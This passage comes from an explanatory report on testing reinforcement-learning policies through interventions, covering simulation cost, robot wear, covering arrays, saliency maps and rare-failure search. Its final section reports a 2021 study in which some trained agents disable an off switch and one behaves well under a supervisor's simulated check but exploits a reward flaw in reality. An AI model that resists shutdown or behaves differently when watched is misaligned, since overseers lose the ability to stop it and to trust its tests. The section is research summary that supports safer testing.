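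Kekić and colleagues plotted the average return against the standard deviation of the shifts for each task and chose the point where stronger shifts began to reduce performance significantly. This rule is sensible and easy for other testers to apply, but it limits the explanation to behaviour close to what the policy already does. Small shifts would never produce a completely different stroke, even though one might work much better.

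### A pendulum with a weak side

In the pendulum task, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the policy must swing it back and forth to build up momentum. At each step the reward is

−θ² − 0.1 × (angular velocity)² − 0.001 × (torque)²,

where θ is the angle from upright. A perfect score would be zero. Episodes last 200 steps. Kekić and colleagues shifted the torque during the first 75 steps and used the total reward over the remaining 125 as the target, so Z had to summarise how the early part of an episode affects what follows.

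They studied two policies. For policy A, the heat maps showed high predicted reward when the pendulum started on the right and swung clockwise, and low predicted reward when it started on the left and swung counterclockwise. This was unexpected, since the task is the same in both directions and the starting positions were evenly distributed. In their conference slides, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report mean rewards of −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. The penalty is about 8% larger on the left, and the difference is about 40 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it.

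Anyone who thought to compare the two sides could have found this gap without shifting any actions, so the method helped by suggesting that comparison. The linear version did not suggest it. Its weights for the first half of the mapped period formed no clear pattern, because what matters in policy A is which of two kinds of path the pendulum takes, and a single weight per feature and step cannot express that.

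Policy B had a different fault, and this one appeared in ω. The map indicated that more negative torque would raise the reward, especially later on. Recorded episodes showed that the policy let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction instead of holding it steady at the top, then applied positive torque to swing it through a full turn until it was upright again. A little more negative torque at the top would have stopped it from tipping. The linear version gave the same remedy here, since pushing in one direction was enough. In such cases, an ω map is directly useful to an engineer because it refers to the commands that the controller sends.

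### Early swings and outer balls

The table-tennis policy is a harder case, with more features and a reward that comes only at the end. The clearest pattern was in the joint that provides most of the swing. Predicted returns were high when the arm drew back before the ball arrived and came forward as it arrived, and low when the arm came forward too early. The linear version showed that the moments just before and during contact mattered most, but not which positions at those moments were good or bad.

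Balls were also harder for the policy when they travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net, far from the robot. In the maps for two other joints, postures that held the racket fairly high and far out at contact scored higher than postures that held it low and close to the robot's base.

To check this, Kekić and colleagues plotted where 400 missed balls had passed relative to the racket. More of them passed above it than below, and more passed on the outer side than on the inner side. The racket was therefore often too low and too close in, as the maps suggested. This count does not depend on the fitted model, which makes the diagnosis much more credible. But it is still an observation of the same policy in the same simulator. A more direct test would be to shift the pressures so that the racket reaches higher and further out on outer balls, and see whether the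 policy misses fewer of them.

The finding about early swings draws on interventions, because shifting the pressures changes how the arm moves. No shift changes the flight of the ball, because the episode ends as soon as the racket touches it, so that part of the map shows only which balls were correlated with low returns. The ball is still a plausible cause, since the policy cannot have influenced its flight. But outer balls might also be faster, for example, in which case speed could be the real difficulty. A tester could settle this by launching balls that differ only in direction.

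The end of the heat maps is especially easy to misread. The method requires episodes of equal length, so Kekić and colleagues padded each one with zeros to 150 steps. Since episodes end sooner when the racket hits the ball, a nonzero value at step 120 usually means that the arm has already missed. An algorithm could use this to predict the return very accurately without learning anything about why the arm missed. The pattern of early swings does not have this problem because it occurs before contact.

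### One cause, and only average effects

All of these patterns feed into a single number, Z. If a policy sometimes swings too early and sometimes holds the racket too low, both faults lower Z, and the model cannot separate them. The linear version can learn several independent causes. In the experiment with masses and springs, it correctly separated horizontal from vertical motion. Kekić and colleagues think the nonlinear version could do the same if the loss had extra terms to keep the causes distinct.

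Reducing everything to one number creates a more basic difficulty. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) describes it in general terms: two different changes to the detailed system may correspond to the same change in the summary and yet have different effects, which most definitions of causal abstraction do not allow. This causes no problem in the first toy case, where shifts of 0.1 and 0.3 lower Z by 0.1, as do shifts of 0 and 0.1, and both pairs lower the return by the same amount. On the table-tennis arm, however, one sequence of shifts might cause a few complete misses while another makes every shot land slightly short. If ω assigns them the same value, the two-variable model must predict the same spread of returns for both. Xia and Bareinboim propose a broader kind of abstraction that can handle such cases.

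The method also averages over random shifts, and a policy may have a weak point that random shifts seldom hit. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, look for the worst case instead. They work with imitation-learned policies and train a second network, the adversary, to add small changes to the actions that make the task fail. The size of these changes has a strict limit, which in three of their simulated tasks is 0.005 on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. A state s counts as critical if a small change there can do a lot of damage:

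C(s) = max over allowed δ of Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a),

where a is the demonstrated action and Q estimates how likely the episode is to fail, with higher values for worse prospects. In a task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, the score peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. Nothing has touched anything at that moment, and measures such as the size of the movement did not pick it out. The score shows when precision matters but not what the policy should do differently, which a τ or ω map can suggest. A tester could use both.

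The hammer policy works from camera images, whereas Kekić and colleagues used only tasks with a short list of measured quantities. Shifting the actions of an image-based policy is no harder, but a heat map of individual pixel values would be meaningless to a reader. The researchers suggest first converting the images into recognisable objects or regions. Their experiments also use only continuous actions, such as pressures and torques. A tester can't add 0.1 to a choice between "left" and "right", but could shift the probabilities from which the agent draws its choice.

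How the method compares with other explanations is still largely unknown. The July 2025 version of the paper compares it only with its linear predecessor, and the conference slides feature the same two control tasks. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) lists several other causal approaches to explaining policies, including action-influence models, which use a causal model of the agent's actions and surroundings to answer "why this and not that?" questions. It would also be useful to know whether heat maps help engineers find faults sooner. Experts have at least tried *CausalXRL*, which builds causal diagrams from recorded episodes, in an exploratory study on a real-time strategy game. For table tennis, the most informative next step would be to try the diagnosis on the physical arm, since Kekić and colleagues tested the policy and the explanation only in simulation.

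## Why is this probing done mainly in simulators?

The method of Kekić and colleagues only requires a tester to add numbers to the arm's commands and record the results, which would also work on a physical arm. The main obstacles are the number of episodes required and the damage they could do. Some other interventions also require more control than any physical system offers.

### The cost of ten million episodes

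Kekić and colleagues drew 100,000 sequences of shifts and ran 100 episodes with each, or 10 million episodes in total. This took about 3,400 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour), or 1.2 core-seconds per episode. A stroke lasts about a second, so one core simulates the arm at roughly the speed of the real one. Simulation saves time because many copies can run at once. With 100 cores, the job takes about 34 hours.

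If a real arm needed 5 seconds per ball, including the launch and the return to the starting position, ten million balls would take about 580 days without a pause. Five seconds is a fairly optimistic assumption. During training, the arm that Büchler and colleagues used took about 3.3 seconds per stroke, but its balls were virtual, so nobody had to launch or collect them. Even at that rate, ten million balls would take about 380 days.

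The pendulum analysis used the same number of episodes but only about 150 core-hours per policy, or about 0.05 core-seconds per episode, because the physics is simple. In the standard version of the task, each episode represents 10 seconds, so running the same episodes on a real pendulum would take more than three years per policy.

A laboratory could also run many real arms at once, but it would need about 410 of them to finish in 34 hours. *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (Guist, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) puts the materials for an improved version of the arm at about €14,185, so the materials alone for the fleet would cost about €5.8 million. The simulation costs about €170, at an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour. The arms would also differ slightly from one another. *Physical Atari* (2026), which describes a low-cost robot platform for reinforcement learning, reports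 that even very small differences between two bodies measurably changed performance.

Simulators that run on graphics processors (GPUs) are faster still. *Stylized Table Tennis Robots Skill Learning with Incomplete Human Demonstrations* (2023) describes using 4,096 simulated environments on one GPU to fit about 606 hours of play into about 6 hours of training. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reports up to 340,000 steps per second for a humanoid robot with very simple collision shapes. At that rate, the billion or so steps of the table-tennis analysis would take about 50 minutes. This estimate is optimistic because the benchmark sends the robot zero commands, which leaves out the time a policy needs to choose actions.

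Published simulation speeds can be hard to compare. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites 150,000 steps per second for a robot hand on one GPU and over 900,000 frames per second for a different hand task on eight GPUs. The larger figure, from *Isaac Lab* (2025), is the number of steps divided by the total time spent on simulation and learning, while the smaller one excludes learning time.

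Real-world evaluations are much smaller than simulated ones. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), most robotics studies report success rates from a small number of trials, such as 20 to 40. Few real trials can run in parallel, and people often have to reset the scene carefully and record the outcome by hand. With 40 trials and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Forty trials are therefore enough to detect a serious fault but far too few to find its cause among thousands of variables.

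### Wear, breakage and injury

Shifts large enough to be informative also make the policy perform worse. In a simulator this only lowers the score, but on hardware it causes mistimed swings, collisions with the table and joints driven to their limits, and it would make a walking robot fall over.

The muscular arm tolerates this treatment unusually well. In two training runs, Büchler and colleagues had it make more than 30,000 strokes with noisy commands that sometimes switched a muscle from minimum to maximum pressure. They had limited the pressures so the joints could not overshoot their range. They warn that the same signals would presumably damage a motor-driven arm of similar size, or at least wear it severely.

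Guist and colleagues ran the improved arm for about 25 days and found no significant signs of wear, but the table-tennis analysis would last 23 times as long. When they trained the arm to smash balls, the learning algorithm often pushed it towards its joint limits, so they added a small penalty to the reward. A tester who probes a finished policy can't rely on such a penalty, because the shifts are added after the policy has chosen its action. People near the arm are also at risk. Its racket reaches 12 metres per second, and although its collision forces are similar to those of two common commercial arms moving at about a quarter of its speed, Guist and colleagues caution that it could cause serious injuries at full force.

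Other machines have worn out during ordinary learning, without deliberate probing. The robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) gradually wore holes in its feet. Such wear creates a lot of work. In *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robot tasks that involve close physical contact, the researchers inspected robots and components before and after every run and replaced parts once wear had begun to change the task. If they found damage, they discarded and repeated every trial since the last inspection at which the part was intact. Without such checks, a tester could mistake the effect of a worn part for the effect of an intervention.

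The robot in *Physical Atari* can run for weeks without human help, partly thanks to a protective reflex that responds to high electrical current. But if a safety mechanism reduces a shift whenever the arm is close to a limit, the shift the arm receives depends on the arm's state and is no longer random. The tester then has to analyse the shifts as originally drawn, not as reduced, or the confounding that randomisation was meant to remove may return.

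In simulation, a tester can study damage without breaking real equipment. *OopsieVerse* (2026) describes an add-on for robot simulators that estimates how much the robot and each object are harmed by impacts, squeezing, pulling, temperature and spilled water. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026), researchers dropped a simulated full-size vehicle from heights of 5 to 15 metres to see how it would drive afterwards. Their physical experiments used a vehicle one tenth of the size.

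### What each intervention requires

Interventions differ in how much of the system the tester has to control.

| Intervention | Example | What the tester needs | On a physical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting an action | Adding a small amount to a muscle's pressure command | Access to the command signal | Possible within safe limits |
| Changing the starting conditions | Launching the ball in a different direction | A way to rearrange the scene between episodes | Possible, but slow and never exactly repeatable |
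| Changing the state during an episode | Pushing the agent across a corridor, or altering the ball's speed in flight | A way to change the state while the episode is running | Feasible for a push, very difficult for a ball in flight |
| Replaying an episode with one change | Returning to step 50 of a miss and trying a different swing | An exact copy of the earlier state and the same random seed | Impossible |

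Some physical changes can be made only once. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), researchers used a bolt cutter to buckle or break half of a physical robot's actuators midway through each training episode. Each repetition of this intervention uses up more actuators.

Déletang and colleagues describe how a tester can rewind an episode in a simulator to any step and continue from there. Changing the seed at the start produces a new episode, while changing the state at a later step produces a branch that shares its past with the original. Branches are especially useful for studying events that would never happen on their own, such as a tile of lava appearing next to the agent. Ordinary episodes contain no evidence of how the agent would respond to such an event, so the tester runs a new batch of episodes from that point.

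In the physical world, the same settings do not produce the same episode. Aljalbout and colleagues consider exact repetition impossible on real robots because chance always plays some part. Büchler and colleagues kept the ball launcher's settings fixed and found that the first bounce still varied by around 50 cm. By the time the ball was within reach of the arm, its position varied by around 40 cm in one direction and 50 cm in another, although some of this was camera noise. Their virtual balls replayed recorded flights exactly, but the real arm's movements still varied because its artificial muscles behave differently as they warm up and wear.

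Using the same seed can also save many episodes. Let Y be the return of an ordinary episode and Y′ the return of the same episode with one change. If both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, then

Var(Y′ − Y) = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Two unrelated episodes have a correlation of ρ = 0. If sharing a seed raises ρ to 0.9, the variance falls to a tenth, so the tester needs only a tenth as many pairs for the same precision. The benefit shrinks if a small change makes the rest of the episode completely different, as may happen when a racket narrowly misses a ball.

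Kekić and colleagues needed only access to the command signal, not this kind of control. The full experiment would take too long on a real arm and cause too much wear. Even an unlimited budget would not make it possible to rerun a particular episode to answer a counterfactual question about why it ended in a miss.

### Narrow questions need far fewer trials

The 580-day figure applies to an open-ended search over about 800 pressure commands. Kekić and colleagues used ten million episodes, but this is not a proven minimum. For the linear version of their method, the theoretical minimum would be 801 cases, one undisturbed and 800 with different combinations of shifts. With 100 balls per case, a real arm would need 80,100 balls, which would take less than five days at 5 seconds each. But this minimum ignores sampling noise and assumes the system is linear, so a real study would need considerably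 more.

A tester who suspects a specific flaw needs far fewer trials still. Déletang and colleagues used 1,000 rollouts to show that agent A followed the floor of the maze rather than the reward, but ten trials in physical mazes would almost certainly have been enough. If someone places the reward on the left regardless of the floor, agent A goes left with probability 0.536, so the chance that it does so ten times in a row is about 0.2%.

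A tester could also quickly test the suspicion that outer balls are harder for the table-tennis policy. If the arm hits 90% of central balls and 75% of outer ones, about 100 balls in each direction would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 5 seconds per ball, that takes 17 minutes. If the arm hit 85% of outer balls instead, the tester would need nearly 700 in each direction, or about two hours in total. These hit rates are invented, but with differences of this size, a tester could check one heat-map finding in an afternoon.

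Researchers do run real experiments of this size. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested an imitation-learned policy on five real tasks under seven conditions, including a larger object, a different table colour and no instruction. They ran 20 trials for each combination of task and condition, 700 in total. In simulation, they ran 200 episodes for each combination of 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change, and they report that evaluation on this scale takes less than half a day. The real trials could show whether a particular change mattered, but 20 per combination were enough to reliably detect only large effects.

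### The price of a good simulator

The comparison so far leaves out the work of setting up the simulator. Badithela and colleagues note that setting up a physics simulation can take a long time, especially when it has to match both how the real scene looks and how it moves.

The muscular arm was a particularly difficult case. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,500 random two-second movements of the improved arm and trained neural networks to predict how its joints respond to commands. They tested the networks' accuracy on another 800 movements. A conventional model with 37 fitted parameters did substantially worse. Policies trained entirely in the team's simulator then played table tennis on the real arm. The team believes this was the first successful transfer of this kind for a muscle-driven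 arm with four joints.

The 2,500 movements took only about 1.4 hours of robot time. Most of the effort went into finding a method that worked, which is harder to quantify. Suppose that building and checking a simulator takes one engineer 500 hours, and that each real trial takes two minutes of somebody's time. The simulator then saves time only if the study needs more than 15,000 trials. A typical robotics study runs far fewer than that, but the table-tennis analysis used far more.

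If engineers trained the policy in simulation, they have already done most of the work of building the simulator, and probing adds little more than computer time. For a policy trained on a real machine, as Büchler and colleagues' was, a tester with one narrow question may do better to run a few hundred trials on the machine than to build a simulator.

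## What can interventions miss even in an accurate simulator?

Even if a simulator reproduced the table-tennis arm perfectly, leaving the policy no errors in the physics to exploit, probing the policy could still give a wrong or incomplete picture. Testers can try only some of the possible changes, and the policy may respond to a very strange change in a way that has little to do with normal play. Some failures are also so rare that a million episodes may not include one.

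### Combinations nobody tried

A policy may handle wide balls and a noisy camera separately but fail when they occur together. If a tester lists 20 such factors, each either on or off, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At 1.2 core-seconds per episode, running each combination once in the table-tennis simulator would take about 350 core-hours. With 30 factors, it would take about 360,000 core-hours.

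A covering array is a much smaller set of runs that still includes every combination of settings for any two factors, or any three, or whatever number the tester chooses. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example in which five runs cover every pair of settings for four factors. Applied to table tennis, it could look like this:

| Run | Ball wide | Ball fast | Muscles warm | Camera noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
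| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. But in any three columns, no run has exactly one factor on, so a policy that fails on wide balls only when they are slow and the muscles are cold would pass all five runs.

Twenty factors need only eight runs. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the rule: the smallest number of runs that covers all pairs of k on/off factors is the smallest n for which

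C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Seven runs are too few, since C(6, 4) = 15, but C(7, 4) = 35 is enough. To construct the eight runs, the tester switches everything off in the first. Each factor then gets its own set of four runs from the other seven, and the tester switches it on in those four. Two sets of four out of seven must share at least one run, so both factors are on together somewhere. Since the sets are different but equally large, each also contains a run that the other lacks, which gives the two remaining combinations.

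Eight runs cannot cover all triples of 20 factors, since Lawrence and colleagues list 15 runs as the minimum for just 12 factors. *TestifAI* (2026) states the assumption behind pairwise testing, that most failures involve only a few factors. According to NIST, testing combinations of up to six factors is enough to find all the errors in most software packages. That finding comes from conventional software and may not apply to neural networks, which mix all their inputs together.

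Chance makes each run less informative. If a pair of settings makes the policy fail 30% of the time, a single run with that pair has a 70% chance of passing. Repeating each run nine times reduces the chance of missing the fault to 0.7⁹, or about 4%, but turns eight runs into 72 episodes. If the policy also misses some balls under ordinary conditions, the tester needs even more repetitions. Fixing the starting state and the random seed, as *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does, removes the noise, but the result then holds for only one sequence of chance events. A failure also has many possible causes, because each run with 20 factors contains 190 pairs of settings.

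Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, applied pairwise coverage to four imitation-learned policies that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They combined the actions and objects available in a simulated kitchen into 234 possible instructions, then reduced these to 90 that still covered every pair. Three of the 90 were already in the standard benchmark, and 24 of the other 87 described tasks the robot could reasonably do. None of the four policies completed any of those 24, though they succeeded in 48–92% of episodes on reworded versions of the benchmark's own tasks. One policy, OpenVLA, responded to 17 of the 24 new instructions by carrying out a task from its training. A few new instructions chosen at random would have revealed such a general fault, so pairwise coverage is more valuable for a policy that fails on only a few combinations.

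A covering array includes only the factors that someone has listed. Testers can partly compensate by randomly varying everything they don't deliberately control, so that an important unlisted factor at least causes unexplained differences between repetitions. Random shifts to the actions need no list, but they leave most of the possible shifts untried. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that many different explanations may then fit equally well.

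### Situations the policy would never meet

Large changes are tempting because they tend to have large effects, but they can give the policy inputs unlike any it had in training. If a simulated ball jumps half a metre in mid-flight, the network will still produce eight pressure commands, but these are weak evidence of how it plays ordinary balls.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) raised this problem for saliency maps, then a popular way to explain agents that play Atari games. A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice of action. To make one, a program typically blurs or masks a small region of the image and measures how much the network's output changes. This intervenes on the pixels but not on the game. The game would never draw a screen with a blurred patch, so Atrey and colleagues do not consider such changes "naturalistic",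 and they warn that the network's response may not be well defined.

The researchers instead changed the state of the game and let the game draw the screen. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents were well known for digging a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. But when the researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the highlighting should have stayed much the same.

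In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Different changes to the score, such as freezing it or resetting it at random moments, reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts but produced similar saliency. Moving enemies toward or away from the player barely changed how salient they were. Atrey and colleagues also surveyed 11 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, only three of them backed by further experiments. Their own experiments covered one type of agent in two games, but that is enough to show that a bright region on a saliency map does not establish what an agent is using.

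*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) later tested these maps more systematically, checking how far they depend on what the network has learned and whether the highlighted pixels influence its decisions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues changed the games themselves on a much larger scale. They overwrote values in the games' memory to create more than 224 variations of 33 games, most of them intended to be easier than the original. In Pong, for example, saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, although agents rely on the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is. One variation removes this cue by making the opponent stand still while the ball approaches the agent.

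Human volunteers improved on 13 of 15 games when the games were altered, while IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that held up best, lost more than half its performance on 10. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. The human results suggest that the altered games are not harder, but a network that had been following the right objects might still fail because the images are unfamiliar. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels provide a partial check. Colour changes barely affected them, yet they still did badly after most gameplay changes, so unfamiliar pixels cannot be the whole explanation.

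Finding out what an agent relies on sometimes requires unusual inputs. The grass-sand maze test paired a floor and a reward that the agent had not seen together, although it had seen each separately. Such a test does not measure how often the agent will fail in real-world use, which depends on how often that pairing occurs.

To keep inputs realistic, a tester can start with small changes to things that could also change in normal use, such as the direction of the launcher, and compare the resulting states with those from ordinary episodes. The comparison should cover whole states, because each of the 22 numbers in the table-tennis task can be normal while the combination is impossible, such as a joint angle that does not fit the muscle pressures.

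The same difficulty affects researchers who overwrite values inside a network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common techniques often push the network's internal activity away from its natural distribution. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive. They reduced the risk with an extra training objective that keeps the altered values closer to natural ones.

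### Failures too rare to appear

If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance that n independent episodes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run of successes so long that it would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were p:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A bound of one in a thousand therefore requires about 3,000 failure-free episodes, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million. The table-tennis simulator could run 3 million episodes in 1,000 core-hours, while the real arm, at 5 seconds per ball, would need about 174 days. If one failure occurs, the number of episodes required rises to about 4.7/p.

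The rule assumes that the policy stays the same and that the episodes are independent and representative of actual use. Three million balls from a single launcher setting would give a bound for that setting only.

Measuring a failure rate takes even more episodes than bounding it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states that estimating a rate of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples. For a rate of one in a million, that would be about 100 million episodes, with about 100 failures among them.

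Because waiting for failures takes so long, testers search for them. The simplest kind of search, falsification, looks for any episode in which the policy fails. An algorithm might keep adjusting the flight of the ball in whatever direction lowers the return. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that searching for low rewards works poorly on well-trained agents, whose rewards are nearly always high. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful test gets the same reward, so the search cannot distinguish a near failure from an easy success.

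The method starts with conditions that make the task difficult, such as a high initial speed, and also spreads tests evenly over the other possibilities. It needed less than half as much testing as random testing did. The even spread matters because some failures were isolated points, and because an agent may succeed at a hard task but fail at an easier one.

Falsification can produce failures that require a very improbable sequence of disturbances. Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent, the adversary, to choose a disturbance aₜ at every step, such as an error in a sensor reading. The adversary's reward at each step is log p(aₜ), where p is the tester's model of how probable each disturbance is. If the episode ends without a failure, the adversary receives a large penalty, which is smaller if it came close to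 causing one. The logarithms sum to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the adversary does best by causing a failure with the most probable sequence of disturbances it can find.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy et al., 2026) tried this on the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which by the 3/p rule is compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.15% under that noise. After 1,000 training episodes, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test episodes.

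They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of noise sequences and uses it to produce new ones. DiFS caused nine collisions in 300 episodes (3%).

Both methods choose the noise to cause collisions, so neither percentage is the truck's failure rate. AST's noise sequences were also much less probable than those from DiFS, which were about as likely as the noise in the random tests. AST tends to find the same pattern repeatedly, so hundreds of its collisions may reflect a single fault. The pattern it found still caused a collision in all 200 episodes in which Warner and colleagues increased or decreased the cut-in distance by 5 metres. The truck's brakes could not have prevented four of the nine DiFS collisions, so only five count against the planning software. The noise model represents the worst sensors that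 a safety specification would allow rather than measured sensor errors, and the researchers have not tested whether these failures occur on a real truck.

To estimate a failure rate from a search like this, testers can use importance sampling. They draw disturbances x from a distribution q that produces many failures, then weight each failure by how much q exaggerates its probability. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) defines the weights as p(x)/q(x), which gives

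estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

For example, suppose one ball in 10,000 has extreme spin, and the tester gives extreme spin to half of 1,000 simulated balls. Each extreme-spin ball then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the policy misses 100 of these and none of the ordinary balls, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 50,000. An ordinary ball has a weight of almost 2, so missing just one would add about 0.002 to the estimate, a hundred times its current value.

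The method therefore depends on how well the tester can guess where the failures are. If q seldom produces a kind of failure that p makes reasonably likely, the weights for that failure become extreme and the estimate may collapse. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains this problem for language models. If q never produces that kind of failure, the estimate leaves it out.

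Subset simulation approaches the failure in stages. A tester might start with strokes in which the ball strikes the racket near its edge, use them to generate strokes that hit even closer to the edge, and continue until the racket misses. If one in ten episodes passes at each of six stages, the failure rate is one in a million, but the tester never has to sample an event rarer than one in ten. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques but find them difficult when a scenario has many variables. Formal verification would prove that a system is correct, but *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that it remains hard to apply to large, realistic systems.

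### Predicting behaviour in a changed environment

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on how well an observer who has watched an agent can predict what it will do when something changes, even under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent chooses the decision with the best expected result according to an internal causal model of the world, and this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer knows the agent's goal and has unlimited data on what follows from each decision. The agent then learns that someone will fix a variable at a certain value, and the observer tries to rule out at least one decision.

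Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has seen that 40% of patients have high blood pressure. With the first treatment, half of these patients do well, which is 20% of all patients. With the second, all of them do well, which is 40% of all patients. Now suppose that another drug will give everyone high blood pressure. For the patients who would have had it anyway, the data favour the second treatment by 20 percentage points, measured as a share of all patients. For the other 60%, no data show how they would respond with high blood pressure. The second treatment could be better for all of them or worse for all of them, so its overall advantage lies between

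0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on every observation but differ in which treatment is better. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. Since the agent could have learned either model, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

In this simple setting, the observer can rule out a decision only if the advantage of an alternative in the cases already seen is greater than the share of cases not seen. If 90% of patients already had high blood pressure, an advantage of just over 10 percentage points would be enough. Data from several environments, including experiments on some of the variables, narrow the range further. But if the agent knows that something about a variable will change but not how, the observer cannot rule out any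 decision, however much data there is.

Some of these assumptions are unrealistic, and relaxing them generally makes prediction harder. Allowing the agent's beliefs to differ slightly from the facts widens the range in the medical example to between −0.55 and 0.88. But the theorems concern an observer who can only watch, while a tester with a copy of the table-tennis policy can run it in any environment the simulator can produce. The limit matters most for environments that nobody thought to build, and for agents that change their plans when they receive new information.

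### Agents that adapt to the test

The tests described so far keep the policy's weights fixed. If an agent keeps learning while a tester or a safety system overrides its actions, the overrides become part of its experience. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses this with a modified-action Markov decision process. This adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), to the usual model of states, actions and rewards. The function gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

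What the agent learns depends on the training algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available in the next state. This estimate doesn't account for future overrides, which could prevent the agent from taking that best action. Sarsa uses the value of the next action instead of the best one, and Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the one carried out, including any override. Evolution strategies repeatedly change the policy in ways that raise the total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions.

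The researchers trained all four in small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned one point more in either. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

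| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | What it learns in the simulation-or-reality task |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Chooses reality and tries to exploit the flaw in both places |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | Chooses simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Chooses reality, and exploits the flaw there but not in simulation |

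Evolution strategies earned the most reward and produced the most dangerous policy. The supervisor's simulation was accurate, but simulation and reality were separate states, so the policy could act differently in each. It behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw when acting in reality. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned much less, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be preferable because the supervisor can see the fault.

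Ignoring overrides also has a downside. In a third simulated world, a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward and then makes many of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignore changes to their actions, and the other two avoided it. These worlds are small grids or have only a handful of states, and the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Large neural networks may behave differently.

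Freezing the weights prevents this kind of adaptation during a test. It may still occur between tests if developers repeatedly retrain a policy and keep whichever version passes, because this selects policies by their test results, as an evolution strategy does. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some test scenarios out of both training and the choice between versions.

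## How does a simulator differ from the real system, and how much does it matter?

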